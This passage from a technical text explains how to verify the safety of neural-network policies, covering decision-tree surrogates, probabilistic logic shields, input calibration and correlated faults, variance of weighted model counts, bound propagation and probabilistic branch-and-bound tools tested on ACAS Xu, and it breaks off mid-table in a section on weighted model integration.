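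COOL-MC works well when each state determines what the policy observes. If one state can produce many different observations, as with the robot's sensors, those observations have to become part of the state, so a hundred independent sensors would give up to 2¹⁰⁰ states. The robot example suggests that the two approaches can be combined. A compiled circuit of the policy gives the probability of a miss, 0.098, without listing the readings, and the linear system for the run then needs only three states. The combination works if the readings at each step depend only on the current state and the policy is simple enough to compile.

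### Regions and decision trees

For systems with continuous states, such as positions and speeds, no program can visit every state. Bacci and Parker, in papers from 2020 and 2022, use abstraction to give probabilistic guarantees for neural policies in this setting. As with predicates, grouping states and assuming the worst for each group gives an upper bound rather than an exact value. Finding which actions the network might choose within a region requires methods that work on ranges of inputs, such as bound propagation. According to Vinzent and colleagues, the 2020 paper deals with random faults and the 2022 paper with policies that choose at random. Both cover a fixed number of steps and assume that the environment itself is deterministic.

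An engineer can also replace the network with a decision tree trained to imitate it. The tree tests one feature of the state after another until it reaches an action. It is easy to write in a model checker's language, and with binary features it is already a simple kind of decision diagram. The engineer can then compute the tree's violation probability, but the result does not hold for the network.

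The difference can be large even if the two usually choose the same action. Suppose a tree makes the robot stop if sensor 1 or sensor 2 fires. With an obstacle present, the tree chooses the same action as the majority vote 92.2 per cent of the time. Both sensors miss the obstacle with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the tree's collision probability over three steps is 0.02² × 1.98, or about 0.0008. The true probability for the majority vote is about 23 times as high.

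If an engineer knows how often the tree and the network disagree, the tree's collision probability gives a loose upper bound on the network's. The probability that they disagree at least once in three steps is 1 − 0.922³, or about 0.216. Their runs are identical until the first disagreement, so the network's collision probability is at most 0.0008 + 0.216, or about 0.217, which is roughly twelve times its true value. If the engineer installs the tree in the robot instead of the network, the figure of 0.0008 applies directly.

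## How exact is the answer when the input probabilities are estimates?

A safety rule is usually much smaller than the network it applies to. "Do not accelerate towards an obstacle" needs only a few variables, whereas the network that recognises obstacles in camera images may have millions of parameters. Some systems therefore compile only the rule into a circuit. The network estimates the probabilities of facts such as "obstacle ahead", and the circuit uses these estimates as its weights. This avoids compiling wide layers, but the circuit's exact arithmetic cannot correct errors in the estimates.

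### A shield with a circuit inside

A shield is a component between a policy and its environment that prevents or discourages unsafe actions. Many shields reject every action that breaks a rule. To do so they need a definite answer about each obstacle, so they round a network's 0.6 to "yes" and its 0.4 to "no". Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use the probabilities directly. An engineer writes the rule in ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules with probabilities, and a compiler turns it into a circuit once. At every step, a network supplies the probabilities of the relevant facts, and the circuit gives P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield then replaces the policy's probability π(a | s) of choosing that action with

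π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s),

where P(safe | s) is the average of P(safe | s, a) over the policy's own choices.

In their driving example, the network gives a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle in front, and under the rule, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The original policy accelerates half the time. If we assume for simplicity that no other action can cause a crash, the policy is safe with probability 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 = 0.64. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22, which raises the probability of being safe to 0.84. A risk of 0.16 remains because the shield makes dangerous actions rarer but does not forbid them.

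The shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original, as measured by the circuit. Its safety is the average of P(safe | s, a)² divided by the average of P(safe | s, a), and the average of squares is always at least the square of the average. The circuit also provides derivatives, so the training algorithm can penalise unsafe policies by adding −log P(safe | s), computed for the shielded policy, to the loss.

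Yang, Marra and colleagues tested the method on three games. The agent collects stars and avoids fires in the first, does the same with moving fires in the second, and drives round a track without touching the grass in the third. Pre-trained networks that were more than 99 per cent accurate supplied the facts. Over 600,000 training steps, agents with the shield committed 51 per cent fewer violations than agents without one and about 25 per cent fewer than agents with a rejecting shield. They also scored slightly higher.

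With perfect sensors, the reduction in violations compared with unshielded agents was almost the same, at 50 per cent, so sensor errors probably caused few of the violations that remained. In the driving game, the facts given to the shield did not include the car's inertia, so no probability computed from them could show that the car was going too fast to stay on the track. In that game, the rejecting shield led to 18 per cent more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors.

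A rule can look further ahead if the agent has more sensors around it. The table shows what this required in the game with moving fires.

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Compilation | Evaluation | Violations (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 s | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 s | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 s | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 s | 27.39 s | – |

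Looking further ahead made the agent safer, but the circuit grew quickly. At four steps, the difficulty was evaluating the circuit rather than compiling it. If each of 600,000 training steps needed one 27-second evaluation, training would take about 190 days.

### What the number is exact for

The probability of 0.28 in the driving example is exact if the probability of an obstacle is 0.8 and the probability of a crash, given an obstacle, is 0.9. A network produced the first number and an engineer wrote down the second. The circuit adds no error, but an error in either number carries over to the result.

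The network's probabilities are right on average if it is calibrated, meaning that an obstacle is present in 80 per cent of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.8. If an obstacle is actually present in 95 per cent of those images, accelerating is safe with probability 0.145, about half the computed value.

A network can be accurate but poorly calibrated. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.0001 to an obstacle in every image it classifies as clear, but one in a hundred of these images contains an obstacle. The network is right about 99 per cent of these images, but the circuit gives a crash probability of 0.00009 for accelerating when the true figure is 0.009, a hundred times higher. Yang, Marra and colleagues counted actual violations, so their main results are evidence that the shield helps but don't show whether its probabilities match the observed frequencies.

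Some inputs are not even estimates of a probability. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent its own shield. In one of their games, the stag hunt, two players earn most by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts it alone is penalised. Hunting a hare is safe but earns less. One shield steers the players towards choosing the stag 60 per cent of the time. Its inputs measure how far a player's past choices are from that target, and the program treats these distances as probabilities. The circuit still computes a weighted count exactly, but the result is a score for following a norm, not the probability of any event.

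The shields steered the players well. Unshielded players settled on hares and earned about 2 per round, while players whose shield forbade hares earned 5. With the 60 per cent target, players chose the stag 58 per cent of the time on average. In a grid version of the game, Chatterji and Acar compared a weak and a strong shield. Agents under the weak shield scored 0.96 for safety and caught about 13 stags per episode, while those under the strong shield scored 0.95 and caught about 77. Each safety score measures compliance with that shield's own rules, so comparing the two scores gives little information about behaviour.

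Chatterji and Acar also prove that a group of shielded agents is, in expectation, at least as safe as the same group without shields, judged by each agent's own rules. The guarantee is relative and does not limit the probability of a violation at a given step.

### Longer plans

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid the growth of the multi-step circuit by shielding whole manoeuvres, called options, such as "drive to the next crossing on the left". They define the safety of an option o that starts in state s and lasts T steps as

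P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s₀, a₀) × P(safe | s₁, a₁) × … × P(safe | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})],

where E is the average over all the ways the option might unfold. A small circuit supplies each factor. Multiplying them assumes that, once the states and actions are known, safety at one step is independent of safety at the others. As with the robot's ten obstacles, the product is wrong if a single hidden fault affects every step.

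Computing the average exactly would require a model of the environment. Ascari and colleagues instead train a second network, the safety critic, to estimate it. After each step, they move the critic's estimate towards the circuit's value for that step multiplied by the critic's own estimate for the rest of the option. They prove that the exact version of this calculation has a single solution if every option ends within a fixed number of steps. The trained critic only approximates that solution, with no bound on its error, so the figure for a whole option is an estimate even though each step's inference is exact.

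Their tests used a simulated city where an agent had to avoid pedestrians near a school. On the smaller of two maps, agents with a critic trained beforehand committed 98 per cent fewer violations than agents with the one-step shield. The reduction was 75 per cent when the critic learned alongside the policy. On the larger map, the one-step shield kept violations low, but agents using it never learned to reach the goal.

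The sensors in these tests had no noise, but on the smaller map the rule was incomplete. With probability 0.3, the agent repeated its previous action instead of the one it had chosen. The logic program left this out and treated stopping as always safe. An agent that has just moved towards a pedestrian in the next cell and now chooses to stop will therefore collide with probability 0.3, although the circuit computes a probability of 0. The critic can learn to avoid such situations earlier, because it learns from what happens after each action.

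### When the image changes slightly

A network's estimates may also change because of tiny disturbances in its input. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, ask how far the circuit's output can move if every pixel may change by up to ε. In their driving example, one network estimates whether a dashcam image shows a red light or a car in front, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule requires the vehicle to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of the two actions. The compiled rule is the polynomial

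p(brake) + p(accelerate) × (1 − p(red light)) × (1 − p(car)).

With probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car, the polynomial gives 0.724. It treats braking and accelerating as a single choice. If a program treated them as independent events, it would give positive probability to doing both or neither, and the same inputs would give only 0.497.

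If a verifier has found a range for each network output, the polynomial's highest and lowest values occur when every output is at one end of its range, because the polynomial is linear in each output. For the robot's vote, the right ends are easy to find, because a more reliable sensor always lowers the risk. In general, a program may have to try all 2ⁿ combinations for n outputs, with one weighted count for each. Manginas and colleagues prove that finding the exact bounds is NP^#P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with a model counter. Compiling the rule first makes each count fast, but the search over combinations is still NP-hard.

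They therefore join the networks and the circuit into one calculation and use a standard bound-propagation tool to push ranges through all of it. The bounds are sound but can be loose. For example, the robot stops with probability 0.94A + 0.56(1 − A), where A is the reliability of sensor 1. If A is between 0.85 and 0.95, the true range is 0.883 to 0.921. A program that treats A and 1 − A as separate ranges gets 0.827 to 0.977, because it allows both to be high or both to be low at once.

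Manginas and colleagues tested how much precision this loses in practice, using a network that reads handwritten digits and a circuit that computes the probability of each possible sum. They compared their method with a hybrid that also uses ranges for the network but searches for the exact bounds of the circuit. The table gives the average bounds on the probability of the correct sum when ε is 0.001.

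| Digits | Ranges throughout | Exact search in the circuit | Proved robust, ranges | Proved robust, exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871 to 0.982 | 0.871 to 0.981 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815 to 0.974 | 0.815 to 0.972 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 0.763 to 0.965 | 0.764 to 0.962 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 0.716 to 0.958 | 0.731 to 0.928 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The exact search brought little improvement and became impractical as the sums grew longer. With six digits, it finished less than 5 per cent of the cases in 72 hours. With ε at 0.01, it finished none of the cases with five or six digits, while the relaxed method completed every experiment.

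The driving test used real dashcam images of 240 by 320 pixels and two six-layer networks, which were about 97 and 96 per cent accurate. Checking an image took 0.09 seconds. An image counted as robust if the probability of satisfying the rule stayed above 0.5. Robustness could be proved for 96.8 per cent of images at an ε of 0.00001, 82.6 per cent at 0.0001, and none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The bounds may be loose, so the networks could be more robust than these figures suggest, but the guarantees are too narrow to cover rain, glare or a dirty lens. A threshold of 0.5 is also low for a safety rule, and a badly calibrated network can still be robust.

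### Faults with a common cause

Even if each probability is correct, the answer can be wrong when the facts depend on each other. Suppose a robot has three sensors that each work with probability 0.99, and it needs at least two of them. If they fail independently, the probability that the robot misses an obstacle is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298.

Suppose a power fault disables all three sensors with probability 0.001. The figure becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000298, or about 0.0013, more than four times as high. An engineer can include the fault in the circuit as one extra variable, but only if they know it exists. Testing the sensors one at a time would hardly reveal it, because each still works with probability 0.989.

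Extra sensors give little protection against such a fault. If there are five sensors, three of which must work, and they fail independently, the probability of system failure is about 0.00001, a thirtieth of the figure for three sensors. With the power fault included, the probability is 0.00101, only 22 per cent lower than with three sensors.

If nothing is known about how the failures are related, the three reliabilities of 0.99 only limit the probability of missing an obstacle to between 0 and 0.015. It is 0 if no two sensors ever fail together, and 0.015 if sensors only ever fail in pairs, because the three failure rates add up to 0.03 and each paired failure is counted twice in that sum. The upper bound is about fifty times the probability for independent sensors.

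Neural networks that supply a circuit's input probabilities usually have this problem built in. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) point out that most such systems assume the facts are independent given the image, so that the network needs only one output per fact instead of one for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. Suppose an image shows a traffic light that is certainly either red or green, but doesn't show which. The correct probabilities are ½ for "only red" and ½ for "only green". If the network instead outputs ½ for each colour separately, the circuit computes a probability of ¼ that both lights are on.

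Training the network through a circuit can make this worse by producing overconfident inputs for that circuit. A network trained to satisfy the rule "not both" can do so fully only by setting the probability of red or of green to 0, although nothing in the image justifies either choice. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that an independent network satisfies any rule with certainty only if it fixes some facts at 0 or 1 and those facts alone guarantee the rule. Yang, Marra and colleagues avoided this pressure by training their sensor networks beforehand. According to *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), the network can also represent dependence if it is given hidden variables or the structure of a Bayesian network.

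Some systems also assume that the rules are independent of one another. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that no exact compiler can handle an ordinary 9-by-9 Sudoku, which has 810 rules that each require two cells to differ. A common shortcut is to compute the probability of each rule separately and multiply the results, but the error can be arbitrarily large. For example, if ten rules all fail in fog and hold otherwise, and fog has a probability of 0.1, then all ten hold with probability 0.9, but the product is about 0.35. The paper instead approximates the combined rules with compressed tables that preserve many of the dependencies, and its estimates are orders of magnitude more accurate. They are still approximations, so anyone who sees "weighted model count" in a description of such a system should check whether the count is exact.

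### Which estimate matters most

The derivatives that helped to diagnose a violation also show how much an error in one weight changes the violation probability. For the original robot, raising the reliability of sensor 1 by d lowers the violation probability by 0.38d, since that probability is 0.06 if the sensor fires and 0.44 if it doesn't. This is exact for a change of any size, as long as the other reliabilities stay the same, because the violation probability is linear in each reliability.

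In the example with the power fault, the derivative is almost 1 for the probability of the fault but about 0.02 for the failure probability of a single sensor. Underestimating the fault's probability by 0.0005 therefore causes about as large an error in the answer as underestimating one sensor's failure probability by 0.025, which is more than twice the estimate itself.

Derivatives show the effect of an error but not how large the error is likely to be. In *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach*, Nakamura, Nishino and Yasuda (2026) account for both by treating each weight as a random quantity with a known mean and variance, and computing the variance of the weighted count. If engineers estimated the robot's reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 from 100 tests of each sensor, the standard deviation of an estimate p is about √(p(1 − p)/100).

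| Sensor | Effect of reliability on the violation probability | Standard deviation of the estimate | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | 0.030 | 28% |
| 2 | −0.34 | 0.040 | 40% |
| 3 | −0.26 | 0.046 | 31% |

The three effects and their small interactions give the violation probability of 0.098 a standard deviation of 0.021, so its third decimal place is meaningless for the real robot. The result is most sensitive to sensor 1, but further tests of sensor 2 would reduce the uncertainty most. A total of 1,000 tests of sensor 2 would lower the standard deviation to 0.017.

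A larger circuit needs a method that does not list all its models. The variance of a count is its covariance with itself, which is a sum over all pairs of models. The algorithm of Nakamura and colleagues works through pairs of gates instead. At an OR gate, determinism lets it add the covariances of the inputs. At an AND gate, it needs both members of the pair to divide the variables in the same way, so that the two halves are independent. Suppose one gate multiplies the counts F and G, and the other multiplies F′ and G′, where F and F′ depend on the weights of one half of the variables and G and G′ on those of the other. Let c₁ be the covariance of F and F′ and m₁ the product of their means, and let c₂ and m₂ be the same quantities for G and G′. The covariance of the two gates is then

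(c₁ + m₁)(c₂ + m₂) − m₁m₂.

Structured d-DNNFs, which include SDDs and ordered BDDs, satisfy this condition because all their AND gates follow the same vtree. For these circuits, the running time is quadratic in the circuit's size, whereas an ordinary weighted count takes linear time.

For general d-DNNFs, no polynomial-time method for computing the variance of the count exists unless P = NP, although the count itself can be computed in polynomial time. The same is true of BDDs that test variables in different orders on different paths. Nakamura and colleagues prove this by choosing artificial weights for which the number of models two formulas share can be computed from the covariance of their counts. A polynomial-time method for the covariance could then be used to check whether one formula implies the other, which is hard for these circuits. The covariance can in turn be computed from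 the variance of a slightly larger circuit, so computing the variance must be hard too. Someone who compiles a policy with d4 to get the smallest circuit may therefore be unable to compute the uncertainty of the answer, and an SDD may be the better choice even if it is larger.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the algorithm on 70 published Bayesian networks with between 3 and 122 variables. Once the networks were compiled into SDDs, computing the variance took at most 0.025 seconds. In a network about algae in water, the probability of one outcome was 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.062, assuming that each parameter was about as uncertain as an estimate from ten observations. A decision that depends on whether the probability is below 0.55 would therefore be unreliable. The team then reduced the variance of each of the 43 parameters to a tenth of its original value, one parameter at a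 time. The most useful reduction was to a parameter of a variable other than the outcome, and it lowered the variance of the result by 26 per cent.

The method assumes that errors in different weights are independent. If engineers tested all three robot sensors on the same clear days, all three reliability estimates may be too high. With fully correlated errors, the standard deviation of the violation probability would be about 0.037 instead of 0.021. A variance also doesn't guarantee that the true value lies within a particular range.

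### Error rates from a limited number of tests

Confidence intervals for the weights give a guarantee. If the sensors worked in 90, 80 and 70 of their 100 tests, the 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson intervals are 0.824 to 0.951, 0.708 to 0.873, and 0.600 to 0.788. Evaluating the circuit at the lower ends and then at the upper ends shows that the violation probability is between 0.041 and 0.197. Each interval has at most a 0.05 probability of missing the true value, so all three are right with at least 85 per cent confidence. The result is a PAC guarantee with a wide margin around the exact count of 0.098, and it still assumes that the sensors fail independently.

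Scarbro and Mangal (2026) build a shield on such intervals in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They assume that engineers know how the system moves from state to state but have to estimate how often its network misidentifies each state. They use labelled data to compute an interval for the probability of each network output in each true state. While the system runs, the shield tracks every probability distribution over the states that is compatible with these intervals and the network's outputs so far. It allows an action only if the action has at least a chosen probability β of being acceptable under every such distribution.

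In their example, the probability of state 1 is known to be between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then produces an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is at least

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.538,

and the opposite extremes give at most 0.871. An action that is safe only in state 1 is therefore blocked if β is 0.6. A shield that used the middle of each range would put the probability of state 1 at about 0.73 and allow the action.

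The exact set of possible distributions soon becomes too complicated to store, so Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a larger, simpler set. This keeps the shield sound but makes it more cautious. The method worked on their smaller test problems but was too slow for the largest. A sampling version handled larger problems, but without the same guarantee.

With a chosen confidence over the collection of the data, all the intervals contain the true error rates. If they do, every action the shield allows meets the threshold. The intervals remain valid when a new policy visits some states more often, because they describe the network's errors separately for each state. They may not remain valid if those errors change. For example, if the engineers collected their images in clear weather and the system later runs in fog, the true rates may lie outside the intervals, and the guarantee no longer applies.

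## What can bound propagation prove about networks with real-valued inputs?

Knowledge compilation requires inputs that take finitely many values. Many controllers take distances, speeds and angles as inputs, which are real numbers, so there is no finite list of cases to merge or count. Bound propagation starts from a box, meaning a range for every input, and computes a range that provably contains the network's output for every point in the box. If the outputs in that range are all safe or all unsafe, this one calculation classifies every input in the box, even though there are infinitely many.

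### Bounding two neurons

Suppose a robot sets its speed v from two range sensors, whose readings x and y lie between 0 (blocked) and 1 (clear). Its network has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x + y − 0.5)

h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

v = h₁ − ½h₂

The safety property is v ≤ 0.75, where v is the robot's speed. When x + y > 1, both neurons are active and v = ½(x + y). Otherwise, v is at most 0.5. The robot therefore violates the property exactly when x + y > 1.5.

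Interval propagation handles one operation at a time. Since x + y lies between 0 and 2, the first neuron's sum lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and the second's between −1 and 1. After the ReLU, h₁ is between 0 and 1.5 and h₂ is between 0 and 1. This bounds v between −0.5 and 1.5, but its true range is 0 to 1. The upper bound is loose because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, although h₁ is only that large when h₂ is large too.

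Linear relaxation keeps track of this dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines. If a neuron's sum z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is never above the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins its two end points. It is also never below αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. For the first neuron, this gives h₁ ≤ 0.75(x + y). For the second, a slope of 1 gives h₂ ≥ x + y − 1. Together,

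v ≤ 0.75(x + y) − ½(x + y − 1) = 0.25(x + y) + 0.5 ≤ 1,

which is the true maximum. With a slope of ¼ for the first neuron, the same method gives a lower bound of −0.125. CROWN, the best-known version of this method, works backwards from the output through all the layers.

If a neuron's sum cannot change sign within the box, the neuron is linear there and needs no approximation. Cutting a box into smaller ones makes more neurons linear, so the bounds get tighter.

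### From ranges to probabilities

Suppose the two readings are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The inputs that break the rule form a triangle with area 0.125, which is the true violation probability. A program can bound this area without computing the triangle itself, by cutting the square into boxes and computing bounds on the speed in each. As with the partly checked table of sensor readings, the total probability of the boxes it proves unsafe is a lower bound, and 1 minus the total for the boxes it proves safe is an upper bound.

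Over the whole square, the speed may be anywhere up to 1, so the program cannot classify the square as safe or unsafe. Halving both sides gives four boxes. Linear relaxation with suitable slopes proves three of them safe, leaving only the box where both readings exceed 0.5 undecided. Halving the sides of that box gives one safe box, one unsafe box (apart from a single corner, which has probability zero) and two undecided ones.

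| Rounds of halving | Undecided boxes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.0938 | 0.1563 |
| 10 | 512 | 0.1248 | 0.1252 |

Interval propagation alone would give only the range 0 to 0.375 after two rounds. For example, in the box where both readings are above 0.75, it bounds the speed between 0.5 and 1.25, which is too wide a range to show whether the box is safe or unsafe. Both neurons are linear there, so linear bounds give the exact range, 0.75 to 1.

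Each round after the first halves the gap between the bounds and doubles the number of undecided boxes, because these boxes lie along a line. With three inputs, the boundary between safe and unsafe is a surface, so halving the gap takes about four times as many boxes. With d inputs, it takes about 2ᵈ⁻¹ times as many, or 16 times for five inputs and 256 for nine. For a 784-pixel image, the method is infeasible unless very few pixels matter.

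### Exact counts by splitting

Marzari and colleagues turned this kind of splitting into an exact count. Instead of bounds, their algorithm uses a complete yes-or-no verifier to check whether a box contains a violation and whether it contains a safe point. The box's violation rate is 0 if it contains no violation and 1 if it contains no safe point. If it contains both, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half.

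This procedure may never end for real-valued inputs, because no finite number of boxes fills the robot's triangle exactly. Marzari and colleagues therefore limit the inputs to a fixed number of decimal places. With two decimal places, the robot has 10,201 possible pairs of readings, and 1,275 of them (12.499 per cent) break the rule.

Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violating inputs is #P-complete by building on an earlier proof that yes-or-no verification is NP-complete. The earlier proof turns any logical formula of a standard type into a network and a safety property. Marzari and colleagues showed that the network's violating inputs correspond one-to-one to the formula's models, so a program that counts the violations also counts the models.

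In tests, the exact algorithm took between 196 and 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons. It did not finish within 24 hours for networks with five or ten inputs.

### Following one random half

CountingProVe, a second algorithm by Marzari and colleagues, replaces the exact count with bounds that hold with high confidence. It samples random points in the current box to find violations, cuts the box at their median so that about half lie on each side, and picks either side with equal probability. It repeats this until the violations in the remaining box can be counted exactly in a fraction of a second. After s cuts, it multiplies that count by 2ˢ.

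For the robot, half of the violations have x above 0.854. If the program cuts there, the violations on each side have a probability of 0.0625, so doubling gives the correct 0.125 whichever side the coin toss selects. If it cuts at 0.5 instead, all the violations are on one side, and the estimate is either 0.25 or 0, which still averages 0.125. In general, each violation remains after s coin tosses with probability 2⁻ˢ, and doubling once per toss compensates for this, so the estimate is right on average wherever the program cuts.

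To get a lower bound, the program divides each estimate by 2^β, for a small positive β, so the average result is 2^−β times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so a single result is too high with probability at most 2^−β. The program makes t independent runs and keeps the smallest result, which is too high only if all t results are, so the error probability is at most 2^−βt. Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, which gives at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8 per cent. Counting safe points in the same way gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Both bounds hold with at least 98.4 per cent confidence, slightly less than the 99 per cent in their results table.

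Bad cuts weaken the lower bound but don't make it invalid. If one run in 350 ends in a box without violations, that run's lower bound is zero. The method also needs violations common enough to find at random, because it uses them to choose the cuts.

For test networks with two inputs, CountingProVe took about 40 minutes and gave intervals around 3 percentage points wide. It took about two hours with five inputs and five hours with ten, so its running time grew far more slowly than the number of boxes in an exact count.

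Marzari and colleagues also tested CountingProVe on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft and a standard benchmark for verifiers. Its 45 networks each have five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and six layers of 50 neurons. One safety property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the highest of the five scores when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Yes-or-no verifiers had found violations of this property in 34 of the networks. CountingProVe took about four hours per network on five of these.

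| Network | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| 2_1 | 0.45% to 5.01% |
| 2_3 | 1.23% to 4.21% |
| 2_4 | 0.74% to 3.43% |
| 2_5 | 1.67% to 4.10% |
| 2_7 | 2.35% to 5.22% |

These intervals show that the violations are not isolated points. But all five intervals overlap, so they do not determine which network is safest, and choosing the safest network was one reason for counting.

### Bounds that are certain at any time

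*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) avoids both the complete verifier and the coin tosses. Its algorithm, PV, is a faster version of the procedure in the robot example. PV takes the undecided boxes with the highest probability, uses CROWN to bound the network's output in many of them at once, and updates the two totals. It then cuts each box that is still undecided along one input. To choose that input, it tries each possible cut with fast interval propagation and picks the one that should give the tightest bounds. The probability bounds are certain at every step, apart from small rounding errors that the implementation ignores, so a user can stop as soon as the required limit lies outside them.

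PV works with any input distribution that has a formula for the probability of a box, including Bayesian networks and mixtures of simple distributions, so the inputs can be non-uniform or dependent. For correlated Gaussian inputs, a user adds a linear layer before the network to produce them from independent Gaussians. PV can also split inputs that are unbounded, integer-valued or categorical.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true probability under three conditions. The output must have zero probability of lying exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The bounds on the output must shrink to a point as a box does, which they prove for CROWN. PV must eventually cut along every input and return to every undecided box that has positive probability. PV then decides whether the risk is below a given limit, unless the limit equals the true probability. For the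 robot, whose true risk is 0.125, it would never decide whether the risk is at most 0.125. The rule PV used to choose inputs in the experiments does not meet the condition on cutting. A variant that cuts the longest side at regular intervals does, and it performed about as well. The bounds on the probability are valid with either rule.

The table shows results for the same ACAS Xu property, with all inputs equally likely. ProVe_SLR is a faster exact counter, and ε-ProVe is a sampling tool whose upper bound holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. Both are by Marzari and others. The times for ProVe_SLR come from its own publication and were measured on more powerful hardware.

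| Network | PV, 10 seconds | PV, 1 minute | PV, 1 hour | ProVe_SLR | ε-ProVe, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 3.61% (65 s) |
| 4_9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.73% (20 s) |
| 5_8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 4.52% (57 s) |

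After an hour, PV's bounds are tight enough to rank these three networks with certainty, but the gap between them shrinks slowly. If halving the gap takes 16 times as long with five inputs, going from one minute to one hour should shrink it by a factor of about 2.8. It shrank by a factor of 2.6 for two of the networks and 7.4 for the third.

PV also did well against older tools that give guaranteed bounds. On a set of fairness problems with networks of only one or two hidden neurons, its median time was 4 seconds, against 44 seconds for FairSquare. On robustness problems for one ACAS Xu network, PV took 21 seconds on average, while SpaceScanner's developers had reported 33 minutes on better hardware. In these problems, only two of the five inputs varied, each by at most 5 per cent of its range. The conference version, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch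 and Bound*, describes the gain as a drop from tens of minutes to tens of seconds.

To find PV's limits, Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark from US census data with between one and eight inputs. PV checked whether a network with ten hidden neurons predicts high incomes for men and women at similar rates. It finished within 30 minutes with up to seven inputs but reached the one-hour time limit with eight. Network size had little effect. With four inputs, PV handled networks with up to 10,000 neurons in one layer, whereas layer width was the main obstacle to compiling binarized networks. However, the larger networks predicted no better than the small ones, so their decision boundaries may have been just as simple. PV could take much longer on a network whose extra neurons make its boundary more complex.

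### Cutting along the boundary

Better cuts reduce the number of boxes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, run the network on random points in a box and mostly keep those whose outputs are close to the limit. They then fit a regression tree to these points. Each branch cuts the box along one input, so the leaves are smaller boxes that roughly follow the boundary. CROWN checks every leaf, and the random points only affect where the cuts go, so the bounds are still certain.

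Li and colleagues tested the method with Gaussian inputs. For nine ACAS Xu networks, the gap between the bounds was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after at most six and a half minutes. ProbStar, an older tool that works only with ReLU networks, left gaps of 4.6 to 12 points. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the new method left gaps of 8 to 65 points. These gaps are wider partly because the program stopped cutting boxes at a probability of 0.001 for the rocket but at 0.00001 for ACAS Xu. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They also compared their method with plain splitting along the longest side, which timed out on all nine ACAS Xu networks. PV chooses its cuts more carefully than that, so the comparison does not show whether their method is faster than PV.

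### Integrating over slanted regions

Boxes fit the robot's triangle badly because its long side is slanted. Weighted model integration (WMI) works with the slanted regions themselves. It extends weighted model counting to formulas that contain linear inequalities between real variables as well as true-or-false variables. For a formula φ and a weight function w,

WMI(φ, w) = Σ_μ ∫_μ w(x) dx,

where μ runs over the ways of making the inequalities and the other variables true or false that satisfy φ and do not contradict each other. Each μ describes a region with flat sides, and the integral adds up the weight in that region. If there are no real variables, there is nothing to integrate, and WMI becomes weighted model counting.

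A ReLU neuron is easy to express in this form because it is either active, with a positive sum, or inactive. Three inequalities matter for the robot, one for each neuron and one for the speed limit. Only four of the eight combinations of their truth values are possible.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Speed above 0.75 | Region | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
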